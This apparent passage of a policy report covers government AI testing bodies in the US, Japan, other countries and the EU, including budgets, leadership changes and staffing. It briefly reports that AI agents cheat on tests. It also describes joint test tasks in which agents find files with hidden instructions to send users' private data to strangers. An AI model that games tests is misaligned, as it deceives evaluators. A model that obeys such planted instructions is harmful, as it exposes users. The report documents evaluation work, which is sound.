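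The center often needs no agreement to test Chinese models, because their developers publish the weights. It examined DeepSeek's model and concluded that the model underperformed in areas including accuracy, security and cost efficiency. It also assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, 2026. UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 too, to see how far open models lag behind closed ones. The American center's mandate suggests using such tests instead to compare a rival country's systems with American ones and look for hidden malicious behavior.

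The center is charged with ensuring American dominance of AI standards, which may give it a motive to find fault with Chinese products. This is a reason to check its methods, but it doesn't make the findings wrong. Outside researchers can run their own tests on any model whose weights are public, so a badly biased result would be fairly easy to expose. They can't check the center's work on unreleased American models this way.

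The center also studies evaluation methods. One post on its research blog discusses AI agents that cheat on tests, a behavior UK AISI found in all of its cyber evaluations. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who co-wrote a paper on testing agents, describes a related problem in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). An agent may book the right flight but make a huge mistake along the way, and an evaluator who checks only the booking will miss it. Kapoor says there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

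Companies may be under more pressure to cooperate than the word "voluntary" suggests. The center's parent department also controls exports, and Lutnick's 2025 statement told the center to coordinate with the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles those controls. In June 2026 the department imposed export controls on Anthropic. The center's director at the time, Chris Fall, then took part in talks with Anthropic executives about restoring access to two of its models, according to a Politico report cited in Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* A developer therefore has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the center, but also reason to be careful about what it reveals, because the department that receives the test results can restrict its sales.

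Companies may also come to rely less on government testing. Anthropic and OpenAI have been promoting independent firms that vet their safety practices, and the companies can limit what those firms see or stop using them. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn told the Associated Press that this leaves government evaluators with an "unclear mission". The center still has access to classified facilities and to defense and intelligence specialists, which a private auditor would struggle to match.

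### Ten million dollars a year

The center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press. If an employee costs $250,000 a year, including benefits and office space, the whole allocation would pay for 40 people, fewer than half of UK AISI's technical staff, and leave nothing for computing. The center also borrows experts from other agencies, but they have their own jobs to do.

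A small budget probably limits which tests the center can run. Repeating an existing set of questions on each new model is fairly cheap, but building a simulated company network takes months of skilled work, as does recruiting volunteers for an experiment on whether AI helps novices with laboratory tasks.

OpenAI is among those asking for the center to have more resources and responsibilities. It made this request in a policy blueprint published in June 2026, and its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, praised the center's sophisticated testing. At the time, the White House was giving security officials a larger role in evaluating models, and AI analysts thought these officials might slow down releases. OpenAI may have supported the center because it preferred to have its models tested by an examiner it already knew.

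### Two directors in four months

The center has lacked stable leadership throughout 2026. In April the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run it. He was gone within days, and accounts of how this happened differ.

The department says it chose someone else while Burns was still onboarding. An official thanked him for his willingness to serve, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). The Wall Street Journal instead reported, in an article that Hindustan Times published as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, that Burns was already days into the job when the White House abruptly asked him to resign. The White House acted after it realized that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited by MeriTalk.

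The administration was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic at the time. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's request for unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a risk to the supply chain. Some officials thought Burns had lost the job because of the dispute, but the department never gave this as its reason.

If they were right, the center has a recruiting problem that goes beyond one post. Many people who know how to evaluate frontier models learned at a frontier developer. UK AISI's longtime chief technology officer, for example, came from OpenAI. An American applicant now has to consider whether a former employer will fall out with the White House, and may decide a job in industry is safer as well as better paid.

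Fall, who took the job instead, had a more conventional background for a government science manager. He has a doctorate in neuroscience and ran the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned in July 2026, after about three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a new director in the coming weeks.

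It had not done so by November 8, more than three months later. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University who became NIST's director on June 30, has been acting head of the center since Fall left. He also runs the rest of NIST, so he can give the center only part of his time.

### The move towards the White House

On October 12, 2026, the news website The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House. It cited an unnamed White House official, according to a Reuters summary carried by CNA. The three would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The article didn't name the officials, and Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department for comment.

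The White House official justified the plan by saying that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI. This is plausible, since the center had lost two directors by then and had only a part-time head. But the official spoke anonymously and gave only one side's explanation of a problem between two offices.

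White House involvement may have begun well before October. A senior Commerce official, also unnamed, told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the center about six months earlier, which would have been around April, when Fall replaced Burns. In June, according to the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources, administration officials including Cairncross told the center to stop publishing its model assessments. If the Commerce official is right, Cairncross was already one of the center's managers by then.

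On November 8, the Associated Press published a second account, in which two former government officials said that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The former officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. The White House didn't respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the center. This may be the October plan in operation or a looser arrangement that covers more people. The two reports support each other on the general direction, although neither is based on a published order. Critics quoted by the Associated Press worry about political influence over the findings, while others expect the center to gain prominence and perhaps money.

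The center officially remains at NIST. In late November its page was still on NIST's website, and the mandate there still described work with other parts of NIST. Its staff have an acting director at NIST and, if the reports are accurate, further managers at the White House whose authority nobody has set out in public. In Britain, by contrast, the government announced UK AISI's move to the Cabinet Office and published the new arrangement, so staff can look up which minister is responsible for the institute.

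Another body may also influence the center's work. On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. The Force reports to the president and his chief of staff. Under the announcement, it is responsible for dealing with AI companies on the government's behalf, a role that overlaps with the center's as industry's main point of contact.

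On November 19, administration officials said that Cairncross was leaving and that Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, would succeed him. A person familiar with the decision told the Wall Street Journal that Trump thought Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. It is unclear whether Davies will take over Cairncross's reported share in managing the center.

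## Other national institutes and their host organizations

Several countries have founded AI institutes with far fewer people than UK AISI. A small institute usually works inside an older organization, which supplies its contracts, pay scales and computer systems and often lends it staff. The host could therefore strongly affect the research. A university might favor papers and grants, a standards or promotion agency might favor guidance and testing tools, and a ministry might mostly want advice. Japan is a good first example because its institute and its government have both written candidly about the arrangement.

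### Japan: guides from a promotion agency

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) opened in February 2024. Its secretariat is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), now also called the Innovation Platform Agency, which answers to the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. Twelve ministries and agencies and five public bodies, including the research laboratory RIKEN, take part in the institute's work. The Cabinet Office leads a council that reviews policy, and the institute's director, Akiko Murakami, chairs a separate committee for its projects. Murakami is also chief data officer of the insurance group Sompo Holdings, according to an overview by J-AISI (2026).

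J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) describes the drawbacks of this arrangement. The institute is a "virtual organization" whose members follow different rules for handling information, and its many layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly. Limits on civil servants' pay also hinder recruitment. In March 2026, the institute had about 30 staff, some part-time.

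The institute mostly publishes guidance for companies. It has written guides to evaluating AI systems, attacking them to find weaknesses, managing data quality and appointing a chief AI officer. Its standards staff also chaired the committees that drafted two Japanese industrial standards. This is roughly what one would expect from an agency that promotes good practice in information technology.

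Japan's Cabinet Office (2026), in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* ("Directions for strengthening AISI"), concluded instead that the institute produced only guides because it lacked people and money. It could not build evaluation tools or test models itself, and it did not check models for backdoors or deliberate manipulation. The paper lists a budget of ¥380 million, or about £1.9 million at the paper's exchange rate.

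J-AISI's main technical product of 2025 was an open-source tool, released in September, that companies can use to run the tests its guides recommend. J-AISI presents the tool as its own development. The Cabinet Office describes what is probably the same tool, an automatic checker for harmful output, and says J-AISI paid NEC and other companies to build it, then released it under J-AISI's name. The Cabinet Office adds that another public body, the National Institute of Informatics, created safety datasets for Japanese language models, which J-AISI shared with other countries under its own name.

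In December 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to aim for a staff of 200 at Japan's AI safety institute, like UK AISI's. By then a supplementary budget included ¥8.8 billion to strengthen the institute, 23 times the earlier figure and about two-thirds of what UK AISI gets in a year. Some of this money is for research on robot safety at a partner laboratory. The Cabinet Office's roadmap sets lower targets of 60 staff in the first year and 100 within three years. Ministries were asked to lend 13 people, mostly for one or two years each.

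If J-AISI uses the new money to start testing frontier models while it is still part of IPA, its budget was probably a larger obstacle than its host. There are early signs of a change. In March 2026 the institute had six teams, including separate ones for guides, standards and industrial use. By July it had three, with one for planning, one for evaluation and research, and one for security.

But the government is changing the host's rules at the same time. According to the Cabinet Office's earlier paper, *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応* (a response to proposals from the ruling party), the economy ministry and IPA are revising pay rules so the institute can offer higher and more flexible salaries. The Cabinet Office also wants to share formal responsibility for the institute, which requires a change in the law. If the institute's work improves, it will be hard to separate the effect of the money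 from that of these reforms.

### Do the hosts explain the work?

The table shows the hosts of five institutes and some of the technical work that each country contributed in 2025 or 2026.

| Country | Host | Technical work |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | IPA, a promotion agency | Open-source tool for testing AI systems |
| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | Joint test of AI agents; guidance on testing whole systems |
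| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a public laboratory | Experiments on model size and agents' safety |
| Canada | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, a ministry | Guidance on what evaluators should disclose |
| Australia | Department of Industry, Science and Resources, a ministry | Checks on human scoring and new metrics for the joint test |

South Korea fits the expected pattern quite well, because its contribution looks like laboratory work. In an international test of AI agents (AI systems that can use tools to carry out tasks), the Korean team varied one model's "temperature", which controls how random its output is. It tried eleven settings, ran the test five times at each, and found no significant effect on safety. The team also compared six other models and found that larger ones generally behaved more safely, but one large model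 did worse on fraud than its smaller version. The team could not tell whether the large model was more willing to help with fraud or the automated grader had made mistakes.

Singapore's institute fits this pattern less well, because it is at a university but its recent work consists of practical guidance and running shared tests. Its 2026 paper, which a standards agency could easily have published, covers how to test an entire AI system, such as a customer service agent with access to a database. Most tests cover only the underlying model. The institute recommends that evaluators build a realistic environment and score both the result and how the system reached it.

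Canada's institute is in a ministry but also supports a lot of outside research. The government gave it C$50 million over five years when it opened in 2024, and much of its research takes place at the National Research Council or through CIFAR, a research charity. In July 2025 it joined UK AISI in launching the Alignment Project's grants. Its 2026 paper, which is closer to what one would expect from a ministry, advises evaluators to be as open as possible about their aims and methods but to withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or break a model's safeguards.

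Australia took part in international tests before it had an institute. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, reports that the department relied on researchers from Data61, a branch of the national science agency CSIRO, for the multilingual test in early 2025. The new institute has A$29.9 million and was still recruiting its first leaders in late 2025 or early 2026, according to an unofficial source, Longterm Wiki's *Australian AI Safety Institute*.

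India announced its institute in January 2025 as a hub-and-spoke network under the electronics and IT ministry, in which universities and other partners would do the research. In such a network, the partners may influence the methods more than the ministry does.

The host's type is therefore a weak predictor of a small institute's work. A better predictor may be whose researchers the institute can borrow. Japan's institute relied on a public laboratory's datasets and a company's engineers, and Australia's industry department used Data61's scientists. However, some of the work in the table came from joint projects in which the countries divided the tasks among themselves, so it may reflect that agreement more than what each host would have chosen.

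### The international network

Most of these institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United States initiated it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the members adopted the current name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, and the UK became coordinator.

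The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). India is not a member, although the network met there in February 2026.

The network works mainly on methods. It completed its first guidance for independent evaluators when its members met in Seoul in July 2026. The guidance covers how to define the purpose of a test, choose suitable benchmarks, bring out a model's full ability and keep useful logs. It also explains how to make results comparable, for example by reporting the settings under which a model produced its answers.

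The members have also run joint tests. In the first, they tested a model with two software toolkits, UK AISI's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, and discussed how differences in method affected the results. In the second, they translated prompts into ten languages and tested two open-weight models. This produced 6,000 new prompts, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*. Singapore AISI's *Improving methodologies for AI model evaluations across global languages* reports that human speakers of the languages found errors in the automated scores.

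### Testing agents in nine languages

The third test, published in July 2025, covered AI agents and had two parts. UK AISI led the part on cyberattacks, and Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*).

For the fraud and leakage part, the members took most of the tasks from public benchmarks. They often had to turn a question into an instruction, changing "how can I do this?" to "do this for me". Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks on subjects such as phishing and impersonation. The members then translated the tasks from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, which gave 156 tasks in each language. The agents used simulated tools, so no real money moved when an agent agreed to transfer stolen funds.

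Some tasks were openly harmful requests, and the agent passed only if it refused. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file with a hidden malicious instruction, such as an order to send the user's private data to a stranger. The agent failed if it either followed that instruction or refused the original task. A third group was harmless but easy to handle badly, such as a request to post a set of tweets, one of which contained a password.

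Singapore ran a larger closed model and a smaller open-weight model as agents, and the other members scored the results in their own languages. Two other models graded the same results so the members could check whether automated graders agreed with people.

| Measure | Larger closed model | Smaller open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate as an agent | About 46% | About 23% |
| Range across languages | About 33% to 57% | About 14% to 35% |
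| Disagreement with human scorers, for the models used as graders | 15% to 36% | 23% to 41% |

The low pass rates reflect the agents' skill and the quality of the test as well as safety. An agent could fail a harmless task because it couldn't use the tools, and about 30% of harmless tasks in English failed in execution. Translation also caused some failures. If the members translated a person's name in the task but not in the matching tool, the agent might look for someone who didn't exist.

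The comparison between languages is weaker still. English did slightly better overall, but only because of the larger model's results. Each model ran once per language, and with 156 tasks, a pass rate near 46% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The results support the claim that both agents often behaved unsafely or failed, but they are too imprecise to rank the languages reliably.

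Automated graders were usually more lenient than people, except in Mandarin, and disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In one task, a user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal account, and the graders classified the request as harmless. An institute that relied on automated grading alone could therefore overestimate how safe an agent is, and the error would probably be larger in languages with less training data.

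The French team found a possible improvement to the grader's instructions, which originally required it to identify the type of task even though the testers already knew. The team removed this step and added a question about whether the agent's tools had failed, which helps distinguish an unsafe agent from an incompetent one.

### What small institutes gain from the network

A small institute would struggle to run such a test alone, because it would need people who can read Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili and also judge whether an AI agent has behaved safely. In the joint test, each institute could score one to three languages and get results for nine. Other institutes could also check its judgments, as Australia, Japan and South Korea did when they reviewed Singapore's English scores.

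The network's members contribute unequally to the harder technical work. Only three, including the EU AI Office, ran the cyber evaluations, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). An institute without security engineers can learn from the results, but it can't build a realistic network for an agent to attack or tell whether someone else's test has a subtle flaw. The US belongs to the network but is not among the participants listed in the reports on the multilingual and agent tests.

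Membership doesn't give an institute access to unreleased models either. Japan signed its own cooperation agreement with Anthropic in October 2025, covering shared information, evaluation tools and discussions of future technology, but the published summary includes no commitment to early access. Japan's ruling party wants developers to commission J-AISI to test their models before release. Developers may see little reason to commission these tests until J-AISI can offer something that UK AISI and the US institute don't, such as expert testing in Japanese.

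The network could do more for its poorer members if it had its own money. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, from a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed joint funding for a secretariat and for working groups with members that lack resources. This funding would help most with translation and shared software, where one team's work can serve everyone, and less with national security testing, because governments may refuse to share the necessary secrets even with close allies.

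France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to first establish who will use a result and what finding would change that person's decision. They should then start with light tests and test further only if these turn up something worrying. This approach is sensible for an institute with 30 staff, but it could miss dangerous abilities that appear only after weeks of expert work.

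## The EU AI Office: technical staff inside a regulator

The EU AI Office belongs to the same international network as these institutes, but its staff also enforce a law. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. On August 2, 2026, it gained the power to investigate and fine companies that break the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The rules had already applied for a year by then (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

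Unlike UK AISI and the US institute, the AI Office can order a developer to fix its model, so its technical staff need to know what the law requires and whether they can prove that a company has broken it.

### From legal powers to technical work

The Act calls a company that puts a model on the market a "provider". All providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm. The Commission's list of these risks includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

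Much of the technical agenda follows from these duties. The Office can't judge whether a provider has dealt with harmful manipulation unless its staff can measure it. The list also covers bias, which UK AISI's no longer does, so a researcher in Brussels could justify studying discrimination by a general-purpose model. Hiring software, by contrast, would mostly be a matter for national authorities, under rules that don't apply until December 2027.

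The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertised enforcement jobs in July 2026 for ten kinds of technology specialist, as well as lawyers, operations staff and paralegals. The advertisement doesn't assign each specialist to a legal power, so the matches in the table are inferences from the skills it describes.

| What the Office can do | What its staff have to find out | Specialists sought |
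|---|---|---|
| Classify a model as posing systemic risk | How much computing power went into training it, what it can do and how many people use it | Infrastructure specialists; forecasters and quantitative analysts |
| Request documents and information | What to ask for, and whether the answers are complete and plausible | Machine-learning specialists; legal officers; operations staff to track exchanges with providers |
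| Evaluate a model | How capable it is and how well its safeguards work | Safety, security and software specialists; social scientists; experts in particular risks |
| Order corrective measures | Which changes would reduce the risk, and whether the provider has made them | Safety specialists; audit and compliance specialists |
| Fine a provider | Whether the evidence proves a breach | Legal officers and paralegals, working with technical staff |

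Classification depends partly on a compute threshold like those Bucknall discussed. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations), according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as the size of its training dataset or its number of registered users. A provider just below the threshold has a reason to keep its count low, so the Office needs people who can check the calculation.

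The maximum fine for a provider of a general-purpose model is €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also interview a company's staff during an investigation and cut off its access to the EU market, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*.

### When a test becomes evidence

The new technology specialists may join lawyers and policy experts on case teams that investigate possible infringements, sometimes together with national authorities. They may therefore have to defend a test against a company that wants to discredit it. A result like UK AISI's 3 completed attacks in 10 runs is useful to a minister who wants an early warning, but in a legal case the provider's lawyers could point out that ten runs give an imprecise estimate. A case team would probably want many more runs and a careful record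 of every setting.

Providers of models with systemic risk have to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and tampering. A dangerous capability is not in itself a breach, so the Office's staff have to judge a company's own tests and safeguards as well as its model. Research on what makes a risk assessment adequate could be more useful to them than another measurement of hacking skill.

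Some of the questions will come from outside the Office. It has launched separate tools for complaints and whistleblowing, and a channel for companies that build products on someone else's model, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. A well-documented complaint could force its researchers to spend months on a subject they would not have chosen.

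Their work will also depend on how willing the Commission is to open cases. A Commission official told Soares that the Office plans a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organizations behind an open letter to the Commission's leaders, wants the Office to use its powers "actively and early". She expects the first three to six months to set the tone for years, and she thinks the Office should focus on the few providers with the most capable models.

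The Commission has political reasons to be cautious. When it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. If the Office mostly relies on dialogue, its technical staff will probably spend more time reading providers' documents and less collecting evidence for fines.

The Office can also get some of its testing done elsewhere. The Commission plans to set up an EU capacity to evaluate advanced models for cybersecurity, which should be running in 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU action plan targets AI misuse*. The EU's cybersecurity agency (ENISA) and the Commission's science service (the Joint Research Centre) will build a secure platform for testing AI in simulated environments.

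### Staff numbers

Euronews (2024) reported that in May 2024 the Commission planned an office of 140 people and still had to recruit about 80 of them. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the Office had more than 125 staff by autumn 2025 and planned to add 35 by the end of the year. Those hires would have brought it to about 160.

It probably missed this target. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that the Office had "more than 140" staff in June 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. The figures come from a parliamentary reply by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. After the news about Anthropic's Mythos model, a Polish member of the European Parliament had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules.

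Virkkunen said that most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. This suggests that the unit has roughly 20 to 40 technical staff, compared with over 100 at UK AISI. The difference may be slightly smaller because the Office's other units also employ technologists. The Office recruited 27 "technology specialists" in two rounds in 2024, some of whom may have joined units other than safety. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the safety and compliance units alone needed at least 200 people.

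The July 2026 advertisement was for about 40 contract posts during 2027, mainly in those two units. Some are for lawyers, operations staff and paralegals, so fewer than 40 are for technologists. The Commission can postpone or cancel the recruitment, because the posts depend on the 2027 budget and on the EU's long-term budget from 2028. At the end of July, KIRO 7 reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. It is unclear whether these are the same posts.

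### How to get hired

Applicants for the 2027 posts had to fill in a form for the AI Office by September 8, 2026, and register separately with EPSO, the EU's personnel selection office. When a post becomes vacant, the department searches the forms for the best matches and may invite those people to a computer-based multiple-choice test, an interview or both. Candidates must pass the test before they can take up a post, but passing does not guarantee a job.

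The EU citizenship requirement probably excludes the most people. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank interface, told Transformer that "the pool of European nationality AI talent is very small". Many of these people have moved to the United States for higher pay, or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. There is also pressure to balance the 27 nationalities among the staff. András Baneth, an expert on EU staffing, thinks this is an unwritten political wish rather than a rule.

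Applicants also need a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of a second. This probably rules out few researchers who meet the citizenship requirement, because most of them use English, an official EU language, at work, though an Irish engineer who speaks only English would not qualify.

The entry test is harder to assess. A multiple-choice test is a poor way to find out whether someone can design a good experiment, so interviewers mostly have to judge that. The main drawback may be the delay. Hiring takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait, according to Risto Uuk, who runs EU policy for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit.

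The first contract lasts one year, and the Commission can extend it to six years in total. Someone who gives up a permanent job and moves to Brussels therefore has only one year guaranteed. These terms could suit a young researcher who wants government experience, but they are less attractive to a senior engineer with a family. The Office also has to let its contract staff go after six years, when they know its methods and the companies well.

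The Office has nevertheless hired some people with strong backgrounds. The safety unit's first member, Jan Brauner, came from Oxford and the think tank RAND. Simon Möller came from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from UK AISI. In 2025, at least two people moved from the Office to UK AISI.

### Pay and money compared with the UK

| | EU AI Office | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised pay | About $55,000 to $120,000 (2025) | £65,000 to £145,000, or about $88,000 to $196,000 (misuse team, 2026) |
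| Nationality | EU citizens only | Nearly all nationalities for many technical posts, subject to vetting |
| Starting funds | €46.5 million, or about $55 million | £100 million, or about $135 million |

The table converts UK salaries at the exchange rate that Transformer used for the starting funds. The advertised UK salaries are much higher than the EU's, but EU staff pay little tax. A British employee on £145,000 keeps about £89,000 after income tax and National Insurance, or roughly $120,000, which is the top of the EU range before any deductions. The gap in take-home pay is therefore probably smaller than the gap in advertised salaries. Both employers pay far less than leading AI companies, where technical staff can easily earn more than a million dollars a year.

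The nationality rules make a clearer difference. Xander Davies, the American who helps lead UK AISI's misuse team, could not have applied to the AI Office without EU citizenship. The Commission's rigid pay scales also leave little room for anything like UK AISI's technical allowance.

UK AISI started with about two and a half times as much money as the Office, according to figures from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The Office also has well over 100 responsibilities, many of which have little to do with frontier models. But it can make providers supply information that UK AISI has to negotiate for, which might save the Office some research. Uuk finds it hard to understand why the EU, with a law to enforce, has been less ambitious about staffing than the UK, which has no equivalent law.

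### Two senior posts

The Office opened in 2024 without a head of its safety unit or a lead scientific adviser. More than 100 days later, Petropoulos and Reddel contrasted this with the early hires in Britain and America in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. The US institute had quickly recruited Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI. They argued that good researchers would be reluctant to join an office without a respected scientist at the top, and that the Commission was very unlikely to already employ one.

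In December 2025, about a year and a half after the Office opened, the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy, to head the safety unit (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). His background suggests that the Commission wanted someone who knew how to make policy and expected the adviser to provide the scientific leadership.

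Applications for the adviser's post closed in December 2024. The post was still vacant the following May despite dozens of applications, according to Euronews (2025). The advertisement said the adviser would lead the scientific approach to general-purpose AI across the Office, focusing particularly on testing and evaluating models.

On July 31, 2026, two days before enforcement began, the Commission announced that Alessandro Abate would be the AI Office's Lead Scientific Advisor. He is a professor of verification and control at Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. He studies how to check and control the behavior of systems that involve chance, including autonomous systems. The Commission had found the outside scientist Petropoulos and Reddel wanted, but the Office built most of its team and prepared for enforcement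 without him.

### Who sits on the scientific panel

The Office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced their appointment on June 1, 2026, more than eight months after applications closed. The Commission can renew the experts' two-year terms.

The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) asked for a doctorate or equivalent experience, and for expertise in at least one of eight areas. These include model evaluation, risk assessment, cyberattacks, protection of models from theft, and compute measurement. The panel can advise on all of these subjects, and the Commission can appoint individual members to evaluate a model on its behalf.

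At least four-fifths of the panel's members must be nationals of EU member states, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Each of these countries should have between one and three members, provided that it has a qualified applicant and the panel still covers the necessary subjects.

Zenner (2025) explains in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that member states had to approve the panel's rules and used this power to press for national quotas. Zenner, who runs Voss's office in the European Parliament, doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would each have a suitable expert. He wanted the Commission to use the exceptions to the quotas and choose people who had tested advanced models independently of the companies that make them.

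The European Commission's list has 49 members who count towards the quota, one more than the minimum of 48. Every EU country has at least one member, as do Iceland and Norway, but Liechtenstein has none. Seven countries have the maximum of three. The other 11 members include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning, and experts from the United States, China and Egypt. Since the rules allowed at most 12 people from elsewhere, the quota may well have kept out some strong candidates.

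The quota is based on nationality, not workplace, which makes it less restrictive. Abate counts towards Italy's share but works at Oxford. Mantas Mazeika, a new panel member, counts towards Lithuania's but works for CAIS, an American nonprofit (CAIS, 2026).

The Commission publishes the members' declarations of interests. On its page about the panel, it gives no totals by employer and says only that most members work in academia and the others in organizations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society. A partial count from institutions' announcements covers the workplaces of nine of the 60 members.

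| Institution | Members announced |
|---|---|
| Cambridge | 3 |
| Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems | 3 |
| Oxford | 1 |
| Medical University of Vienna | 1 |
| CAIS | 1 |

The University of Cambridge announced three members, including the panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. The other announcements come from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, MedUni Vienna (*Matthias Samwald appointed to the EU AI Act’s scientific panel*, 2026), CAIS and ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers that lists Abate among its ten affiliates on the panel. Eight of the nine people are at universities or research institutes, but this is a poor guide to the exact share across the panel, because such institutions may be especially likely to announce appointments.

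### Ties to companies

From the time they apply until their term ends, panel members can't work for or have a contract with a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They must also declare any jobs, consulting, advisory roles and research support from the past five years that involved organizations with an interest in the panel's work, as well as any relevant circumstances of their spouse, parents and children. Someone who left a frontier developer shortly before applying could therefore join the panel, as long as they disclosed the job.

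The two sets of rules differ slightly on contracts. The call for applicants rules out any contract with a provider. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the legal basis for the panel, describes the prohibited relationship as one that "could affect" the expert's independence. The difference could matter for the independent evaluators Zenner wanted, because a company may give them access to its model under a contract. A strict reading would exclude some of the people who know the most about testing unreleased models.

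Under Article 68 of the AI Act, panel members may not take instructions from anyone, and they sign a declaration of confidentiality. But they depend on the Office and the Joint Research Centre for their secretariat, and the Commission chooses which members carry out each task. Abate was still listed as a member on November 5, three months after the Commission announced his appointment as the Office's adviser, though the list may be out of date. If he holds both positions, he is advising the Office while sitting on a panel that is supposed to be independent of it.

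### How the panel raises an alarm

The panel's strongest tool is a "qualified alert", a formal warning to the Office about a particular model. The procedure works as follows:

1. Members decide to prepare an alert, which they can do at any time without a request from the Office. They need a reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk.
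2. They collect evidence. If at least three members ask for a hearing with outsiders, the chair can have the secretariat organize one.
3. They set out the facts and their reasons, and give the provider's contact details.
4. The panel votes. An alert needs the support of a simple majority of all members, which is 31 people if the panel is full.
5. The panel sends the alert through a secure online system, where it can later correct or withdraw it.
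6. The Office has two weeks to decide what to do. If it asks for more information, the alert doesn't count as complete until the panel has provided it.
7. If the Office wants to act, it first informs the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can then request information, evaluate the model or request corrective measures, and three panel members advise the Commission on these steps. If it decides against all of these, it closes the alert.

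An alert can also lead the Commission to designate the model as posing systemic risk, which gives the provider additional duties.

The Office therefore has to consider an alert quickly, but the regulation doesn't require it to do anything about the model or explain why it closed the alert. The Office must give reasons if it refuses a request from the panel to obtain information from a provider.

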